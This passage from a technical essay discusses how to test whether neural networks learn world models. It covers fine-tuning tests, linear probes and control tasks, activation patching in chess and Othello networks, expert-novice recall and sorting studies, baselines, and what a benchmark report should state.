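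Vafa and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning in Othello. Increasing the number of training steps from 10 to 500 changed the Transformer's scores only modestly, but increasing the number of examples from 10 to 500 lowered R-IB from 0.862 to 0.578 and raised D-IB from 0.363 to 0.853. Neither change brought both scores close to 1. Because the scores depend on the number of examples, a benchmark should report results for several numbers of examples.

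Their main reply is that people use foundation models (large networks trained for general use) by adapting them to new tasks, so a representation of the state has limited practical value if the network can't use it when it learns. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, give some support for a link between how well a network represents the state and how well it learns later. They trained Transformers on Rubik's Cubes and found that, with a fixed amount of fine-tuning, the accuracy of a probe for the cube's state strongly predicted how much a network improved in later training by trial and reward.

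This reply justifies the test as a measure of how a network adapts, but poor adaptation still doesn't show that the state is absent. The tester should fine-tune on several kinds of task and include a network known to represent the state, to confirm that the procedure can detect the state. Changing the system after fine-tuning is another useful check. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) does this with planetary networks. It fits each network to 25 known forces per orbit, then reuses the fit after changing one parameter.

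### Kepler's ellipses as a rival hypothesis

A network can also fail because it has learned a different structure from the one the tester proposed. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) first examined how the original orbit network received its data. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated random vector for each bin, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. After training, the vectors still represented the layout of space inaccurately, and the network could hardly calculate gravity without accurate distances.

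The researchers then trained networks on exact coordinates in simplified orbits and varied how many earlier positions each network could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, *R*² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force.

The second result is partly a consequence of the task. Over a short interval Δ*t*, with acceleration **a**, a planet's position **r** changes roughly as follows:

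**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*)Δ*t*²

A network that receives only the last two positions must compute the final term to predict the next one, and that term is proportional to the force per unit of mass. A network that receives 100 positions can fit an ellipse instead, and the longer history also made predictions more accurate. A tester should therefore compare several possible states, including Kepler's ellipses, before concluding that a network has learned only a collection of shortcuts. Liu and colleagues used probes and didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so we don't know whether their networks would pass it.

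### Recalling program code

Psychologists have applied the chess recall experiment to programming. In 1981, Katherine McKeithen and colleagues showed programmers a program with its lines in either normal or scrambled order. Experts recalled much more of the normal program than beginners did, but the advantage disappeared when the lines were scrambled.

Beth Adelson studied which lines of code people remember together. She showed ten participants lines in random order, for 20 seconds each. According to *Source Code Comprehension* (2023), experts recalled larger chunks than novices, and their chunks depended more on meaning than on syntax. For example, a novice might remember several loops together, while an expert might remember a loop with the line that sets its counter to zero.

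Across six groups of programmers in Sala and Gobet's meta-analysis, expertise and recall of scrambled code had an average correlation of 0.36. The average for music was 0.69, but the music tests were probably less random. Some used only five notes, each with nine possible positions, which allows at most 59,049 arrangements, far fewer than a chessboard does. A difference between domains may therefore reflect how thoroughly each test removed familiar patterns.

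Errors in recall are informative too. *Expert Programming Knowledge* describes experiments by Françoise Détienne in which experts debugged a program and then tried to recall it. They sometimes changed a variable's name, and one wrote "while" where the program had "repeat". They seem to have remembered what a part of the program did and then rebuilt the wording.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this experiment on language models. A tester could adapt it by using the short-notes method from the chess chunk test with a program instead of a chess position. The tester should compare the text of the original program with the model's version and run both on the same inputs. A model that renames a variable but keeps the program's behaviour the same has made the kind of error Détienne's experts made.

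### Sorting physics problems

Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser published the best-known sorting study in 1981. They gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had taken a course in mechanics. The participants had to group the problems by how they would solve them, without working out the solutions. The undergraduates mostly grouped problems by visible features, such as springs or sloping surfaces, while the doctoral students mostly grouped them by physical principle, such as conservation of energy.

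Three short problems are enough to separate the two ways of sorting:

- A block slides down a smooth, curved ramp of known height. How fast is it moving at the bottom?
- A block slides down a straight, rough ramp. What is its acceleration?
- A compressed spring launches a ball. How fast does the ball leave the spring?

A tester could give a language model many sets of three physics problems and ask which two in each set have the most similar solutions. In one set, the first two problems might both involve a block on a ramp, while the first and third both use conservation of energy. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The problems should be new, because a general model has probably read about the 1981 study of how experts and novices sort physics problems, and the prompt shouldn't mention experts or principles.

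A model may name the right principle without tending to use it. The tester can check this by adapting the fine-tuning test. The prompt would contain a few problems labelled A or B. Every A problem has a ramp and uses conservation of energy, and every B problem has neither. The model then labels a spring problem that uses conservation of energy. If it answers A, it has extrapolated from the principle, and if it answers B, it has extrapolated from the ramp. The tester should repeat this with many combinations of objects and principles, since a single answer could be a guess.

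### Scrambling without breaking the grammar

Randomly ordered lines of code usually don't form a working program. A network may predict them badly just because they break the grammar, which says little about whether it has learned what programs do. The tester also needs material that is grammatical but has lost its meaning. This program calculates an average:

    total = 0
    for x in items:
        total = total + x
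    average = total / len(items)

If the tester moves the last line to just before the loop, the program still runs, but the average is always zero. As a control, the tester can reorder lines that don't depend on each other, which leaves the result unchanged. A network that has learned what the code does should react more strongly to the first change than to the second.

In medicine, a tester could swap test results between patients of the same age and sex, so that each record is still readable but its findings no longer fit together. A doctor should check the new records, because some swaps will produce a plausible case. In music, swapping whole bars in the same key and metre preserves more of the grammar than shuffling single notes.

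To help check that real and scrambled items match in local grammar, the tester can train a small model that predicts each word or note from only the two or three before it, then select items of both kinds with similar average surprisal under that model. Any remaining difference between the two kinds in the larger network's predictions is less likely to come from local grammar.

### Choosing a standard for correct answers

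A *simulator* can produce unlimited answers and lets the tester change one cause at a time. For code, running the program on test inputs serves the same purpose. But a simulator's answers are only as accurate as its assumptions. The orbit simulator ignored the gravitational pull between planets, so a network that correctly included it would have scored lower. Similarly, a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests omit.

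*Expert consensus* can cover questions for which no simulator exists, such as whether a set of symptoms suggests a particular disease. But experts can share a mistake, and a network trained on their writing may repeat it and score well. The experts should judge the cases independently, without seeing the network's answer.

The third option is to use a *downstream task*, which means judging a network by a later result, such as whether a biopsy confirms its diagnosis. This avoids relying on opinion, but other causes can affect the result. Doctors may treat a high-risk patient so well that the predicted outcome never happens, which makes a correct warning look wrong. A network can also predict the result from a shortcut, such as which hospital took the scan.

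A benchmark builder can use a simulator or a confirmed result wherever one exists, and expert judgement for the rest. If the experts also judge some cases with known answers, their accuracy on those cases indicates how far to trust them on the others.

### When experts disagree

When experts disagree, some may be wrong, or the question may have no single answer. Bennett and Gobet describe two listeners who hear the same unfamiliar piece. One attributes it to Mozart and the other to Beethoven, but they agree that another piece is by Schubert. The composer is a matter of fact, so a test of attribution should use the historical record. A test of which composer the piece sounds like should keep both answers, because it measures the listeners' concepts.

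The majority answer doesn't show how divided the experts were. Suppose seven of ten doctors favour one diagnosis and three favour another. A network that gives these diagnoses probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent has an average surprisal of 0.88 bits on the doctors' answers, the lowest possible. One that gives them 99 and 1 per cent averages 2.0 bits, although both would get full marks for choosing the majority answer. If a later test settles the diagnosis, the benchmark should score the network against that result separately, since the three doctors may have been right.

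Averages can also hide consistent differences between experts. A benchmark builder can look for these by keeping each expert's answers and having them judge some cases twice. An expert who answers the same case differently the second time is probably unsure, while two experts who disagree but each repeat their own answer may be using different concepts.

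## Checking what a benchmark score means

A network can score high on a benchmark without having the structure the benchmark is meant to measure, or score low despite having it. Before interpreting any result, a tester should test several simpler programs on the same items, using the same scoring code. Resolving some of the remaining doubts requires evidence from inside the network, and that evidence has its own problems.

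### Controls and baselines

Guessing sets the lowest useful baseline. The next control is an untrained network, which has the same design as the tested one but keeps its random starting parameters. Its score can't come from learning, so it must come from the design, the input or the scoring. In the Othello fine-tuning test, a trained Transformer did no better than an untrained one on either score.

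A simple heuristic is often a much stronger baseline than guessing. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and selected about 22,500 difficult ones that the Leela Chess Zero network solved and a weaker network didn't. Suppose a benchmark used these puzzles to ask where the opponent's reply to the first move will land. A random guess among the 64 squares would be right 1.6 per cent of the time. A program with no information about how any piece moves could always name the square the first move went to and be right 83 per cent of the time, because the solver often sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it.

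If a network scored 90 per cent on this question, the formula for correcting for chance, with the heuristic's score in place of chance, would give:

(0.90 − 0.83) / (1 − 0.83) = 0.41

On the original 900,000 puzzles, the heuristic would be right only 47 per cent of the time, and the same 90 per cent accuracy would give a score of 0.81. Choosing puzzles that were harder for a weak network therefore made this question easier for the heuristic. The tester should also report the network's accuracy on the 17 per cent of puzzles where the heuristic fails.

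A perfect oracle should get full marks, but some scoring rules prevent this. A program that gives every legal move the same probability follows the rules of chess. In a position with more than 100 legal moves, however, each move gets a probability below 0.01, so a test with an acceptance threshold of 0.01 would treat the program as rejecting all of them. Scoring the oracle would expose the problem. The tester can also damage the oracle deliberately, for example by removing the rule that a king can't castle once it has moved. If the score doesn't fall, the benchmark can't detect when a network is missing that rule.

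A confidence interval shows how far a score might change with another sample of items. For a proportion *p* of *n* independent items, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

A score of 90 per cent on 1,000 puzzles has a margin of error of 1.9 points. If the heuristic fails on 170 of those puzzles and the network solves 41 per cent of them, the margin for that group is 7.4 points. Positions from the same game aren't independent, so the tester should count games instead of positions when calculating the margin.

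When two networks answer the same items, the margin of error for the difference between their scores depends on how often they disagree. Suppose one scores 83 per cent and the other 80 per cent on 1,000 items. If only the first is right on 40 items and only the second on 10, the 3-point difference has a margin of about 1.4 points. If those counts are 165 and 135, the margin is 3.4 points and the difference could be due to chance. Readers can check this only if the benchmark publishes the networks' answers to individual items. A claim about a network design also needs results from several training runs.

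### What a linear probe measures

A network may also contain information that doesn't show in its answers. To look for it, researchers record the network's activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an output, and train a linear probe on them. For each possible label, the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. The network's parameters stay fixed while the probe is trained.

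Karvonen trained probes to read the board from the language model that had learned chess from PGN records. At each layer, or stage of calculation, the model has 512 activations. For each square, a probe converts them into probabilities for 13 labels (six white pieces, six black pieces or empty):

*P* = softmax(*A* · *W*)

Here *A* is the list of activations, *W* is a table of 512 × 13 weights, and softmax turns the 13 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The best set of probes labelled 99.6 per cent of squares correctly in games that weren't used to train it.

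That figure should also be compared with baselines. In a position with 25 pieces, a program that calls every square empty gets 61 per cent of the squares right. Probes on an untrained copy of Karvonen's model reached 74.7 per cent, since even random parameters pass on some information about the input. Probes on the trained model did much better than this, but their lead was smaller when they classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. On that task they scored 90.5 per cent on the trained model and 69.3 per cent on the untrained one.

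A powerful probe can also learn the answers itself instead of finding them in the activations. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to check for this. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. For chess, a tester could give each possible move a random label and train a probe to output the label of the latest move. A high score would show that the probe can memorise which label belongs to which move. The difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task is called *selectivity*. A probe that scores 95 per cent on the board and 90 per cent on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 percentage points, so it provides little evidence about the network.

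Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. For example, material balance, the difference in the total value of the two sides' pieces, is a weighted sum over squares, so a linear probe can calculate it from any activations that linearly represent the piece on each square. The probe would succeed even if the network never compared the two sides' material.

In the best-known early study of this kind in chess, McGrath and colleagues (2021) trained probes for many human concepts at every stage of AlphaZero's network and at many points during its training. The concepts ranged from the presence of a passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop, to a chess engine's full evaluation of a position. The probes predicted many of these concepts more accurately from the network's activations than from its input, which is evidence that the network had calculated something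 relevant. The concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's own evaluations from these concepts. Early in training, material was the main predictor, and king safety and mobility became important only later. They emphasise that their probes measure correlation and can't show that a concept causes the network to choose a move.

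### Whether the network uses the board it represents

Researchers can test for a causal role by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes to match. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues used nonlinear probes to edit the board represented by an Othello model, which then made moves that were legal on the edited board. Neel Nanda and colleagues repeated this with linear probes, which worked once they labelled discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. Karvonen notes that these edits worked in a model trained on synthetic games, but that the same techniques gave poor results in one trained on human games.

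Karvonen then showed that such edits can work in a model trained on human chess games. For each of 5,000 positions, he chose a piece that the model was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2. He subtracted the probe's weights for that piece from the model's activations and left the list of moves in the input unchanged. Without the edit, only 40.5 per cent of the larger model's moves were legal on a board without the piece, mostly because the model still tried to move it. With the edit, 92.0 per cent were legal.

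The edit could have produced part of this rise just by stopping the model from moving the deleted piece. However, the edited model also began to move other pieces onto the deleted piece's square, which is legal only if the square is empty. This lowered its share of legal moves on the original board from 99.9 to 85.4 per cent. The edit therefore seems to have changed the board the model used. As a side effect, it also made nearby pawns less distinct in the model's representation.

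Balogh and Jelasity reached a different conclusion in 2026 when they studied the 24 chess models they had attacked with legal moves. They compared two gradients at the last layer of each model. One gives the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the probe's error in reading the board, and the other gives the direction that would most increase the model's error in predicting the next token. If both tasks relied on the same information, the directions should be related. They measured this with cosine distance, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for directions at right angles. The averages ranged from 0.966 to 1.000, so the gradients were almost at right angles, even in models trained to do both tasks together.

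When the board-state attack made the next-token Lichess model play an illegal move, the move was legal on the board that the probe read from the model's activations in only 19.3 per cent of cases. In the rest, the activations contained enough information to rule the move out, but the model still played it.

These results are strong evidence against assuming that a correctly decoded board determines the next move, but weaker evidence that the models never use a board. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional activation space would also be nearly orthogonal, so the gradients can show that the directions are not aligned at the last layer, but not what happened before it. Karvonen's probes were most accurate before the last layer, at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller model. A network might use the board in its middle layers to select possible moves and no longer use it at the end. The two groups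 also trained different models on different notation, so repeating the gradient test and the edits at every layer of the same model would be a better way to resolve the disagreement.

### Chess concepts in different layers

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for six human concepts in the 270-million-parameter network built by Ruoss and colleagues, including control of the centre and the knight outpost (a square where a knight is hard to drive away). They used labelled positions from ordinary chess and created 240 more from Chess960 games, 40 for each concept. They applied three kinds of probe to layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network.

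For ordinary chess, the best probes for well-defined concepts were about 80 to 85 per cent accurate in early layers, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a move from human concepts towards "alien" representations that help the network to win.

One simpler explanation is that early layers are closest to the input, which already specifies where every piece stands, so a probe may recognise a pawn structure that the network has done little to interpret. Probing an untrained network would test this, but the main results don't include that test. Another is that later layers may store the information in a form that a simple probe can't read, or discard it after using it to choose a move.

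The results for Chess960 are similarly hard to interpret. When the researchers trained probes on ordinary positions and tested them on Chess960, accuracy fell for every concept and every kind of probe. They report a drop of 10 to 20 per cent, but the falls in their detailed results range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, and most are under 10. One of the larger falls was in one probe's knight-outpost score, which went from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent.

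A probe trained on ordinary chess may fail on Chess960 because its weights fit ordinary positions too closely, even if the network represents the concept in both. Probes trained only on Chess960 often did even worse, but 240 positions are very few for a probe with 1,024 or more inputs. Scores also need to be compared with a chance level that depends on how common the concept is. If half the test positions contain it, guessing scores 50 per cent, but if only 40 of 240 do, a probe that always predicts that the concept is absent scores 83 per cent. The study shows that these probes transfer imperfectly, but it doesn't establish that the network lacks the concepts in unfamiliar positions.

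### Look-ahead or multi-move patterns

A network that solves a chess puzzle might evaluate the moves that could follow, or it might recognise a pattern in which the first move is usually good. Either method would produce the same answer. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about which explanation fits Leela's network when it plays without the engine's external search.

In one of Jenner and colleagues' examples, White gives up a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move to h4 before choosing the knight move, and that representation should affect its choice.

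The researchers tested this with *activation patching*. They made a small change to the position that greatly affected Leela's choice but had little effect on a weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations for one square, at one layer, with those from the changed position. If the probability of the correct move fell, the original activations contained information the choice depended on.

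The destination of the solver's second move, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Replacing the activations for that square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55, which would reduce the same 50 per cent only to 37 per cent.

Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head, L12H12, often passes information from that later square to the destination of the first move. Setting a single number in this head to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles. A probe predicted the solver's second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained network. These results cover difficult puzzles that Leela solved, so they don't show how much the network relies on later moves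 in ordinary games.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found similar but weaker effects for the solver's third and fourth moves. In 609 puzzles with two good lines, interfering with a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it represents more than one possibility. The effects also depended strongly on the type of position, for example on whether the opponent captured on the square where the first piece had landed. Cruz concludes that the methods can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

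p.b. (2024), in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, argues for pattern matching. A network might learn that a knight sacrifice on g6 often works when Black's king is on h8 and a white rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it could add exceptions. A black knight on g2 guards h4, for instance, and a black bishop on d2 can return to h6 to block the check. A network that recognises this multi-move pattern must also represent whether h4 is available. Activation patching would therefore reveal that h4 matters under either explanation.

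The two explanations differ in how well the ability should carry over to new cases. A general look-ahead procedure could combine a familiar checkmate with a familiar way of blocking it, even if the two had never occurred together in training. A network that relies on a stored pattern would need to have learned that the block is an exception to it. Some mechanisms fall in between, such as one that works for rook checkmates on any file but not for bishop checkmates, so the result may not clearly favour either explanation.

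p.b. proposed testing the network on positions with surprising, unintuitive solutions, then carried out a version of this test with composed chess problems. Composers often design such problems so that the first move is hard to guess. After filtering, 1,895 problems had only one winning move, and 1,274 of these were forced checkmates in fewer than ten moves. Leela's network chose the correct first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895.

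The results suggest that the network did not find these moves by looking ahead to checkmate. If it had, longer checkmates should have been harder, but the network solved them more often than shorter ones. Correct answers should also have come with high estimates of White's chance of winning, but the average estimate was about 40 per cent for the checkmates it solved, however long they were, and about 30 per cent for those it missed. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to nearly zero even if the network had chosen the winning move.

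This is good evidence that the network often chose the right move without recognising that it was winning. It doesn't rule out look-ahead in easier puzzles. Many first moves may have looked natural for other reasons and, unlike Jenner and colleagues, p.b. didn't exclude problems that a weaker network could solve. p.b. accepts that the results fit a network that relies mainly on patterns but occasionally looks ahead.

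A more controlled test would use a network with one output for the best move and another for whether the position contains a forced checkmate. The researchers would remove one tactical pattern from the checkmate output's training examples but keep it in the move output's. A network that looks ahead could use the moves it predicts to find the checkmate, while a pattern recogniser would have no example connecting that pattern with checkmate. But if the two outputs share most of the network, a narrow pattern might carry over from the move output to the checkmate output without any look-ahead. The test should therefore remove patterns of different breadth, from one arrangement of pieces to all checkmates on the back rank.

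### Correct moves that the network discards

A wrong answer can also be ambiguous, because the network may have favoured the correct solution at an earlier layer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, all of which Leela's network got wrong. They found them with a *logit lens*, which converts the activations at each layer into the move probabilities the network would output if it stopped there. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, the later moves of the correct solution still had the same kind of effect on the network's calculations, though a somewhat smaller one.

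In 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Its late layers gave more weight to safe play. When the researchers changed the activations at layer 13 to make the network respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, a change of the same kind and strength gained 519 correct answers and lost 129, a net gain of 3.9 percentage points, plus or minus about 0.5. Changes in random directions helped much less.

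Not all of the recoveries show that the network had already found the solution. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved. Puzzles contain many sacrifices, so a general preference for aggressive moves would raise the score even if the network had not already found the solutions. Sandmann and colleagues used Jenner and colleagues' methods to identify look-ahead, so their results also don't establish whether a general procedure or a stored pattern produced the solution.

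A tester who has access only to outputs can still check whether a failure comes from the final choice of move. In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's estimate of the chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A tester can collect both estimates with two extra inputs, one for the position after each move. A higher estimate after the correct move shows that the network can recognise the better result, but doesn't prove that it foresaw that position before the move was made.

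### Local rules in Othello

Edits can show that a model uses a board representation, but not how it calculates that board. A 2024 analysis on LessWrong, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argued that the Othello model combines many rules that each cover a small part of the board. One such rule might be that if the player has just moved to b4 and already held d4, an opponent's disc on c4 has changed colour. Many overlapping rules could produce an accurate board in most games, and later layers could use that board to choose legal moves, so successful edits are compatible with this explanation.

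A general procedure would follow each line from the new disc until it reached another disc of the same colour. To test whether a model uses this procedure or a collection of local rules, a tester could group moves by how many discs they turn over and in how many directions. If the model is accurate when a line has one or two discs to turn over but often wrong when it has five or six, it may lack rules for the longer lines. The tester would need to compare positions with similar numbers of discs and legal moves, and check how often each case occurred in training. A consistently high score would make a small collection of local rules less likely, but a large enough collection could still achieve the same score.

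### What a benchmark report must state

The following details allow a reader to judge which conclusions a score supports.

| State in the report | What the reader can check |
|---|---|
| The structure the test targets and the result that would count against the claim | Whether the score bears on the rules, the state, patterns or evaluative concepts |
| The oracle, its version and its search time | How reliable the correct answers are |
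| The source and number of items, and their overlap with the training data | Whether stored answers could explain the score |
| The exact input, prompt, tools, retries and permitted reasoning | How much help the model received |
| The decoding rule, token limit and any acceptance threshold | Whether a different setting could change the verdict |
| The treatment of invalid formats, unfinished answers and early endings | Which failures count as errors about the domain |
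| Scores for chance, a heuristic, an untrained network and a perfect oracle | How much of the score requires learned structure |
| Results for each kind of unfamiliar item, with matched controls | How far the claim extends beyond familiar cases |
| Margins of error and the number of training runs | Whether a difference is likely to recur |
| The method and computing time of any search for failures | How much a failed search is worth |
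| Every item, answer and score, where licences allow | Whether others can repeat or correct the analysis |

A report that uses evidence from inside a network should also state which layers the researchers examined and whether they changed the activations or only decoded them. It should include results for an untrained network and a control task.

The claim that "the model has learned the rules of chess" is too broad for any single score to support. A narrower claim, with invented results, might read: "With greedy decoding, the model gave a legal destination for 977 of 1,000 prompts from unseen human games of 51 to 100 moves. An untrained copy did so for 31. Against an adversary that made only legal moves, the model gave an illegal reply in 480 of 1,000 games." The first result supports a claim about legal destinations in human games of that length. The last shows that the model is not sound,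 meaning that it can produce illegal moves even when all the earlier moves are legal.
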